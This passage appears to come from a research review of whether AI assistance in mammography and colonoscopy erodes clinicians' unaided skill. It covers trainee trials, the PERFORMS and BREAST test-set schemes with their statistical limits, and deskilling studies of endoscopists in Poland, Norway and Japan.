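The group trained with AI did not do worse in any of these trials once the AI was removed. This is evidence that AI readings don't always hinder learning, at least over a few hours.

The evidence that AI improves learning is weaker. Cheng's AI group practised on 100 more X-rays than the other group, which could explain the whole difference. Fu's AI group also had extra guidance on comparing views and choosing the best one. Its lead shrank from 1.7 cases out of 20 to 0.7 in four weeks, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. Alkattan's trial provides little evidence either way, because neither group scored higher after the teaching than before it.

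The trial by He is the best of these, but its first result was an improvement of one correct scan out of 30, which came from fewer false alarms. Trainees who had seen AI in the workshop recognised 74.7% of the cancers, compared with about 79% for those who had not, although this difference was not statistically significant.

The second result is much larger and includes a ten-point rise in the share of cancers recognised. It is also surprising, because 15 scans is very little practice. Trainees who had just lost access to the AI scored higher on the remaining scans than the AI did on the full set of 30. Someone should repeat the experiment before training programmes rely on the result.

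Learning from the same software could also make trainees' mistakes more alike, which matters where two people read each mammogram. He and colleagues simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Committees trained without AI were 5.1 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been unrelated. The shortfall was slightly larger, at 6.4 points, for trainees who had seen AI in the workshop. But it was 2.6 points for trainees who had used AI on the first 15 scans, compared with 5.2 for their control group, so the effect seems to depend on how trainees use the software.

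The closest evidence to mammography comes from breast ultrasound. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that divided 12 residents into three groups. Those who studied alone scored 38 out of 100, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those with an expert teacher scored 54. With about four residents in each group, the study suggests at most that software can help when no teacher is available.

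### Should trainees answer before they see the AI?

Some doctors fear that AI will stop trainees from developing skills. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* describes the concern that early-career doctors who rely on it too much will miss the experience they need. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* adds that they may then be unable to recognise the AI's errors, and catching those errors is the main reason for having a person check its work.

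The best support for this fear comes from outside medicine. He and colleagues cite a study in which students who had used a chatbot for mathematics did worse once they lost access to it. In similar research, performance suffered more among people who received complete solutions than among those who received hints.

The opposing view is that AI can take over some of the work and leave trainees better able to learn. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* compares AI to the calculator, which it argues ultimately strengthened students' mathematics. He et al. argue more specifically that a trainee who sees an AI reading still has the scan in view and can connect the two, whereas a student can copy a chatbot's solution without understanding the problem.

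Whether trainees make that connection probably depends on what reason they have to. The trainees in He's study knew that the AI made mistakes, and the top 3% won a cash prize. In the second experiment, they disagreed with 76% of the AI's wrong readings and 14% of its correct ones. A resident with a long list of mammograms to read may be more tempted to accept the software's answer.

A possible compromise is for trainees to commit to an answer before using the AI as a tutor. They would still practise the whole search, and the AI could point out what they had missed while the case was fresh. Sánchez similarly suggests that doctors in general form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement.

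Having trainees answer before they see the AI's reading is sensible, but none of the trials above compared it with showing the reading from the start. A strict rule may be unnecessary, since trainees in the second experiment by He learned with the AI's reading beside the scan. They might have learned more by answering first, but no group did so.

The trials also mostly tested whether trainees could classify what they saw, using sets of cases in which abnormalities were common. In breast screening, a resident has to find small cancers when fewer than one woman in 100 has one. If AI weakens the habit of searching the whole image, it would do the most harm in screening, and none of these trials would have detected that harm.

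Reading a case before seeing the AI's marks may take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* combined studies of lung CT and estimated that readers took 78 seconds longer per case when they saw the marks after reading the case themselves, and 11 seconds less when they saw them from the start, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no change. For a resident, some of any extra time is useful practice.

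Letting residents decide when to see the AI's reading may not be enough to get them to answer first. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. When the AI's scores were available at the click of a button, the residents asked for them in 70% of cases. A programme that wants residents to answer first would probably need software that hides the AI's reading until they have entered their own.

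### Advice to training programmes

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an editorial from the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology, calls for training programmes to preserve the ability to scan and interpret without AI, while also teaching trainees how to use it. The stated aim is for every operator to be able to work safely when the software is unavailable or wrong.

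The European Society of Radiology recommends teaching about AI from medical school onwards, with hands-on experience and critical evaluation of its output. As Li and colleagues describe it, this advice covers what trainees should know about AI more than when they should see its readings. Many programmes do not yet provide such teaching. In a survey of 155 Turkish radiology residents that Li and colleagues cite, 84.5% had received no formal AI training.

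Li and colleagues suggest that residents read some cases with AI and some without it, under supervision, and record when they accept or overrule its suggestions. They also want researchers to compare how well residents trained with and without AI read unaided cases, and to check whether any gains last for six to twelve months. Programmes that kept the unaided results would have a record of how well each radiologist read alone at the start of their career. Nearly all radiologists now working with AI lack such a record.

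## Test sets as a check on readers' unaided performance

British mammogram readers have taken regular tests on old mammograms since 1991 through the PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) scheme, which provides a record of how well they read unaided. If AI becomes routine in British screening, these results could show whether readers' unaided performance falls. Whether they can do so depends on how precisely the tests measure a reader's skill, and on whether people read a test the way they read in the clinic.

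### How PERFORMS works

All British screening readers must take part, and a new set of 60 cases comes out twice a year, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, describe how the organisers prepare and score the sets, and PERFORMS explains on its website how readers take them:

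1. Experienced breast radiologists choose 60 difficult cases from screening centres around the country. About half show cancer. Pathology results, or a normal mammogram three years later, establish the right answers.
2. The organisers send the images to the reader's centre, where staff load them onto the workstation the reader normally uses.
3. On a website, the reader marks suspicious places and scores them from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant). A score of 3 or more counts as a recall.
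4. The reader gets individual feedback and a comparison with all other readers.

The organisers also flag readers who score far below the rest. The English guidance in *Breast screening* requires a yearly comparison of each reader's test results with their results in the clinic. The test cases are deliberately hard, and PERFORMS discourages trainees from taking part.

Test sets can detect large differences between groups of readers. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 new readers with 726 experienced ones on the same cases. The new readers had lower sensitivity (72.9% against 85.9%) and slightly higher specificity (85.9% against 83.6%), so they recalled women less readily. They were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with a *d′* of about 1.7 against 2.1.

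In October 2021 the organisers used an optional set to try to change how people read, because false alarms in screening were increasing. The set concentrated on harmless features that do not need a recall. Of the 409 readers who took it, 317 also took an ordinary set before it and another after it, and their recall rate was lower on the second. The two sets contained different cases, which may explain some of the fall.

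### BREAST and its effect on readers

Australia has had a similar scheme, BREAST (Breastscreen Reader Assessment Strategy), since 2011. Readers take a test set of 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers, at work or at a conference workshop. The set takes about two hours, and readers see their results as soon as they finish. The screening programme recommends BREAST as professional training, according to *Radiologist Self-training*.

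*Look how far we have come* reports that radiologists who took the test sets regularly increased their lesion sensitivity, the share of cancers they both recalled and located correctly, by 20% to 31%. These are test scores, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the tests.

Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, studied immediate feedback with 25 radiologists in Vietnam. Earlier tests had shown that Vietnamese radiologists often missed spiculated masses, which have strands radiating outwards. The radiologists first read a set of 60 cases with 22 cancers, 19 of them spiculated. They then saw which cancers they had missed and read a second set with 20 cancers, ten of them spiculated.

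The radiologists found about 50% of the spiculated masses in the first set and 60% in the second. Relative to the first set, their overall sensitivity rose by 11.4%, but specificity fell by 18.5% and the area under the ROC curve by 5.4%, so they may mostly have learned to recall patients more readily. However, a measure that also accounts for whether they marked the right place improved by 11%. It is unclear from this study whether they became better readers, because the second set had different and harder cases and no group read both sets without feedback.

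*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the clinical detection rates of 41 readers in New South Wales in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first BREAST set. The median rose from 55 to 62 cancers per 10,000 screens, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). All 41 had taken BREAST, so a general improvement in screening could also explain the rise. However, earlier work by the same team found that participants improved compared with colleagues who had never taken a set.

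Detection rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. Those who improved had started with a lower median detection rate (53) than those who got worse (62), as would happen if both groups were returning to their usual rates. The readers who improved had higher sensitivity and lower specificity on the test, but their area under the ROC curve was not significantly different. The test seems to have identified readers who readily recall patients more than readers who are good at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

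### How AI scores on the same tests

Researchers have also tested Lunit's AI on PERFORMS sets. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* describes a comparison with 552 readers on two sets, and Taib's team later compared the AI with 1,258 readers on ten sets. The table shows the AI's results at the manufacturer's recommended threshold. The results for the two-set comparison come from AuntMinnie.

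| | Readers, two sets | AI, two sets | Readers, ten sets | AI, ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 76% | 89% | 79.2% | 87.4% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.878 | 0.942 |

The AI's lead in the area under the curve was similar in both comparisons, but only the ten-set comparison was large enough to rule out chance. Lunit funded the larger study, though the researchers say the company was not involved in producing it.

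These results mean that a test taken with AI output visible is a poor check on a reader's unaided performance, because someone who copied this AI's decisions would do at least as well as the average reader working alone. Readers view PERFORMS cases on their usual workstations, so a centre that installs AI will have to make sure the software does not add its marks to the test cases.

Readers' skill still matters when software has a high average score, because people and software can fail on different cases. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 35 readers and an AI system developed in Sydney the same 30 BREAST cases, ten of them cancers. The AI had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, against 63% and 68% for the readers. The researchers chose the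 AI's threshold because it worked best on those same cases, which favors the AI. The AI misread seven cases. Six cases were misread by most readers, and only one of these was among the AI's seven. 63% of the readers correctly identified one of the two cancers that the AI missed.

### What a test with 30 cancers can show

Suppose a set contains 30 cancers and a reader's true sensitivity is 80%. The standard error of the reader's score is:

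√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.073

On a test set with about 30 cancers, a reader whose true sensitivity is 80% could easily score anything from 66% to 94%, because the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A year of clinic records is no more precise, because a reader who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, at a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, also sees only about 30 cancers.

Now suppose the organisers flag anyone who finds 18 or fewer of the 30 cancers.

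| Reader's true sensitivity | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 90% |

One test will usually catch a very weak reader, but a reader who has slipped from 80% to 75% will pass 19 times out of 20.

Pooling the results of several tests reduces the margin of error, but slowly. Three years of PERFORMS, or six sets, would include about 180 cancers and reduce the margin to 6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in one reader, the organisers would need about 1,090 cancers from before the change and as many from after it. At two sets a year, that would take 18 years of testing on each side.

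A decline is much easier to detect in a group than in one reader. If 100 readers each take one set before they start using AI and another some years later, the margin of error for their average change is about 2 points. Comparing them with 100 readers who took the same sets but never used AI widens the margin to about 3 points, but it stops a harder second set from looking like a loss of skill. A five-point loss should still be clear. Some readers will lose more skill than others, so a real study would need somewhat larger groups or more sets. Britain has about 800 screening readers, which should be enough.

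### Do test scores match performance in the clinic?

Individual readers' results on test sets only weakly match their results in practice. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, ranked 83 American radiologists on both. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and either could have been due to chance.

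The choice of cases seemed to matter. The correlations were close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. For two sets with 15 cancers, most of them fairly hard to see, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). Obvious cancers do little to separate good readers from weak ones, but Miglioretti and colleagues were less sure why fewer cancers should help. They compared several combinations of sets, so luck may have contributed to the best result.

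Earlier studies disagree about what a test predicts. Among 27 American radiologists, test and clinic results had a correlation of 0.41 for specificity, with no sign of a link for sensitivity. In another study of 20 readers, some measures of cancer detection correlated with clinic results at 0.30 to 0.57, but test specificity did not. Among 39 PERFORMS readers, several measures correlated at 0.29 to 0.41.

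A larger English comparison found a weaker link between test scores and clinical performance. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) divided 447 readers into four groups by their detection and recall rates over three years in the clinic. Readers who found many cancers had significantly better PERFORMS scores than those who found few and raised many false alarms. But their statistics imply that the four groups accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores, comparable to a correlation of 0.19.

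Low correlations do not prove that the tests measure the wrong thing, because chance affects both the test score and the clinic result. Suppose readers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each reader's test and clinic results are both based on 30 cancers. Chance then adds an error of about 7.3 points to each. Even if the test measured exactly the same ability as the clinic, the expected correlation would be only:

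5² ÷ (5² + 7.3²) ≈ 0.32

Real differences between readers may be smaller still. *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of American registries, covers 104 readers who each had at least 30 cancers among the exams they read. The middle 80% of readers had sensitivities between 80.7% and 93.8%, a range of 13 points. The 104 readers averaged about 70 cancers each, and with that number, chance alone would produce a range of about 10 points among equally good readers.

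### How people behave in a test

Readers taking a test know that someone is checking their answers, that cancer is far more common in the test than in screening, and that their mistakes will not harm a patient. The radiologists in the Boston study by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic. But in Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), *The "laboratory" effect*, radiologists did better in the clinic than on the same mammograms in a laboratory. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so a test may exaggerate the gap between good and weak readers.

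In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten Australian readers reread 200 of their own past cases. Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers the reader had found and ten the reader had missed, which set clinic sensitivity for these cases at about 50%. With so many missed cancers in the set, a second reading was likely to produce a higher figure.

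The figures for consistency are more useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between readings in the clinic and on the test was 0.69 to 0.73. When five other readers read one set twice under identical test conditions, agreement between their first and second readings was only 0.77. Most of the inconsistency between clinic and test therefore comes from the normal variation when a reader reads the same image twice.

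A constant distortion in test scores does little harm when the aim is to track change. If a reader always scores five points too high, the difference between two tests is still correct. The organisers can also use *d′* or the area under the ROC curve to separate changes in how readily a reader recalls women from changes in ability.

Changes in effort are harder to detect with a test set. A reader who has come to rely on AI may search every image carefully in a test, knowing that the software is off, but search less carefully on an ordinary day when the software fails. The test would show that the reader can still find cancers, but not that their habits had changed. Inserting old cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, would be a better check on this, though it takes much longer.

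### Monitoring readers who use AI

PERFORMS could be used to monitor skill without many more tests. Readers would take unaided sets before their centre introduces AI and keep taking them afterwards. Readers at centres that introduce AI later would be the comparison group, as long as they took the same sets at the same time. If every centre started together, the organisers could give half the readers one set before the change and another after it, and give the other half the same two sets in reverse order. This would cancel out differences in difficulty between the sets, but not the effects of ageing and experience.

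Readers would also need to take some sets with the AI they use at work, so that the organisers could tell skill loss from automation bias. These assisted sets must include cancers that the AI misses. Ordinary PERFORMS sets have only a few, since Lunit's AI, at the recommended threshold, missed the cancer in 36 of 318 breasts across ten sets, or three or four per set. The closest existing example is the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, which included 14 such cancers among 60 cases. Regular tests with that many might teach readers to distrust the software, so it may be better to add a few to each set and combine the results of many readers.

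The organisers would also have to know when each reader started using AI, what share of their mammograms they read with it, and whether they see its output before or after their own search. Otherwise, someone who uses AI for every mammogram would count the same as someone who rarely does, and a real effect would look smaller than it is. The organisers should also record how many mammograms each person reads a year, since reading fewer could by itself cause a decline.

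No screening programme is known to test readers repeatedly both with and without AI and also record each reader's AI use. PERFORMS already collects repeated unaided results from the same readers, which could not be reconstructed later. But the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, last updated in September 2024, neither requires nor recommends assisted tests or records of each reader's AI use. BREAST could also supply repeated results, but it is not known to combine them with records of AI use.

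So far, researchers have mostly used these schemes to test the software. Yan Chen, who led the comparison with 552 readers, told RSNA that AI's performance can drift over time and that centres will need to keep monitoring it. Researchers could use the EDITH trial to monitor the readers as well. Its British readers should already have PERFORMS results from before the trial, and colleagues at centres outside the trial could serve as a comparison group.

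## Measurements of unaided performance after routine use

No known study has measured the same mammogram readers' unaided performance both before they started using AI and after months or years of use. No screening programme is known to have reported how its readers performed during an AI outage or after it withdrew the software. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026, partly for studies of doctors' unaided performance after a period of AI use, and included only one, on colonoscopy. One person chose the studies and did not aim for completeness. At least two more such studies exist, also on colonoscopy.

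The nearest substitute in mammography is still Lehman's comparison of 107 radiologists who read with and without early CAD, but it has no measurements from before they used CAD. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years. In the first year after their hospitals introduced AI, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and later they rejected fewer. They may have learned from the software or come to trust it too much, but we can't tell which without tests of their unaided reading.

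### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

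Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

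| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the endoscopists worked without the software, their detection rate was six percentage points lower than before their centres had it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In 1996, cardiologists had claimed a similar loss in ECG reading, but they did not measure it.

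This study was observational, though some summaries call it a randomised trial, probably because the centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in colonoscopy. Random assignment decided only whether the software was on or off in the later period. The six-point fall is a comparison between patients who came before the change and patients who came after it, and they were not randomly assigned to those groups.

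### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have had less urgent problems. The centres did 1,382 of the study's examinations after that date, compared with 795 before it.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. This would fit the explanation that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Alternatively, the endoscopists' skill may have declined by more than the software could make up for.

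The researchers reply that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that the fall remained after they adjusted for age and sex. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for referral.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also explain why detection fell further in some groups than in others. It fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres that started with the highest rates (39.7% and 29.4%), and by roughly one and four points at the other two, which started at about 22%. Among the five female endoscopists it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, unless the combined starting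 rate of all four centres happened to be unusually high that autumn.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The objection about adenomas per examination is not very persuasive, because that number fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same as the relative fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

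Two gaps in the data matter more. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether people were hurrying. They also had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so they could not estimate skill loss by subtracting any fall among non-users from the fall among users.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. On average, each did about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations in the table, plus some in the excluded first weeks and perhaps others in screening. That seems too few to erase a skill built over an average of 28 years. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse in effort would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but should be easier to reverse.

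In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The study did not measure those tasks. They also recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the software off. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

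### Taking the software away in Norway

Researchers in Norway followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies to test what happens after AI is removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

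| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the results do not rule out a loss slightly smaller than the Polish one. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five points, from 28.3% to about 23%.

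The less experienced group's apparent gain after the aid was removed is mostly due to differences in which endoscopists did the examinations. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). The group was also still learning, and its last phase came about 17 months after its first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

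Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. Any effect on their habits would then have been at its strongest, and it may fade once the software is permanently removed. That is possible, but the decline among the Polish endoscopists may also have had nothing to do with AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

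If the effect is real but temporary, it would matter most in a sudden outage, when readers would be working without AI days after relying on it, much like the Polish endoscopists.

### Do practising doctors learn from AI?

The Norwegian researchers found no clear sign that readers' gains with AI persisted after its removal. They had predicted that the gains would persist, because they expected readers to learn from seeing what the software caught and to read better alone.

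The most encouraging evidence comes from a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half with AI and half without, in matched patients. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the examinations they did without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

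This is evidence against a large loss of skill, at least among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI. It is weaker evidence that AI taught them anything. All the endoscopists worked at a centre with AI, so three more years of experience could explain the improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but points out that the study covered only one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on the research team. It also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although that study included none.

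*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. They found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But the researchers did not randomise the patients, and invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so more of the patients examined without AI may have had cancer to begin with. Either way, the finding concerns how endoscopists perform while using AI.

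He and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players made better unaided decisions in tournaments after studying the moves of an AI that played better than any human. They also cite a study in which medical organisations that adopted software recommending clinical decisions seemed to learn more slowly from experience. Go players can study the AI's moves at length between games, whereas a mammogram reader with a full list of cases has less time and may wait years to learn whether the software was right.

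In He's own trials, trainees who had learned with AI were more accurate without it than trainees who had never used it. But no known study has tested whether practising mammogram readers improve in this way.

### What carries over to mammography

Colonoscopy and mammogram reading share a risk. In both, a person searches for something small, and eye-tracking studies have found that people look around less when software offers to point it out. The letters about the Polish study cite such an experiment in colonoscopy, and the radiologists in Gommers's study covered less of the breast with AI.

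But an endoscopist also has to create the images. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a growth behind a fold stays hidden until the endoscopist moves the camera. Some of the decline in Poland could have come from less careful handling of the camera. That has no equivalent in reading mammograms, because the images are complete before anyone reads them. A colleague can also examine the same images later.

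A colonoscopy normally has one operator, whereas two people read each mammogram in European screening. A second reader would catch some of the cancers that a less attentive colleague missed. This protection is weaker if both readers have come to rely on the same software, and it disappears if AI replaces one of them.

The MASAI trial provides a rough comparison, because its radiologists also alternated between reading with and without AI. A relative fall as large as the Polish one would have cut their detection without AI from 5.0 to about 4 cancers per 1,000 women, which is below the trial's confidence interval. A fall that large therefore probably did not happen in MASAI, although individual radiologists could have declined without it showing in the rate for pairs of readers.

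Copying the Polish design in mammography would require far more examinations, because endoscopists find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, while screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Researchers would need about 70,000 unaided examinations from before readers started using AI, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4 cancers found per 1,000 women. Test sets contain many cancers, so they are a more practical way to look for such a change.

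### What radiologists say about their own skill

AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 88% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey were concerned about losing skill, especially those with ten years or less in practice. However, their concern about future loss does not show that they had noticed any. The survey also covered all specialties, and the most common uses of AI were summarising research and writing clinical notes.

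Surveys of breast radiologists have concentrated on whether AI is useful. In May 2024, Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues invited 2,264 members of the Society of Breast Imaging to take the survey reported in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026), and 162 (7.2%) replied. About 65% reported better cancer detection as a benefit of AI. Because so few replied, the results may mostly reflect people with strong opinions about AI.

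A later survey had 215 respondents from the same society, 47% of whom used AI to detect breast cancer (RT Medical's *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report*). Among users, 34.7% reported lower recall rates, while 59.3% of non-users expected them (AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*). The survey recorded impressions, and nobody compared them with the radiologists' actual recall rates.

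*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 American radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Only four (6.2%) agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly when the AI marked it negative, and only two said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. The researchers caution that these answers do not measure behaviour.

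Experiments support that caution. The British readers in the eye-tracking study found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they could see its output than when they worked alone. Some of Alberdi's readers did not notice that CAD was missing more cancers than usual.

No published survey seems to have asked breast radiologists whether they now read worse without AI than they used to. They would have little to base an answer on, because those who always have the software on never see their unaided results.
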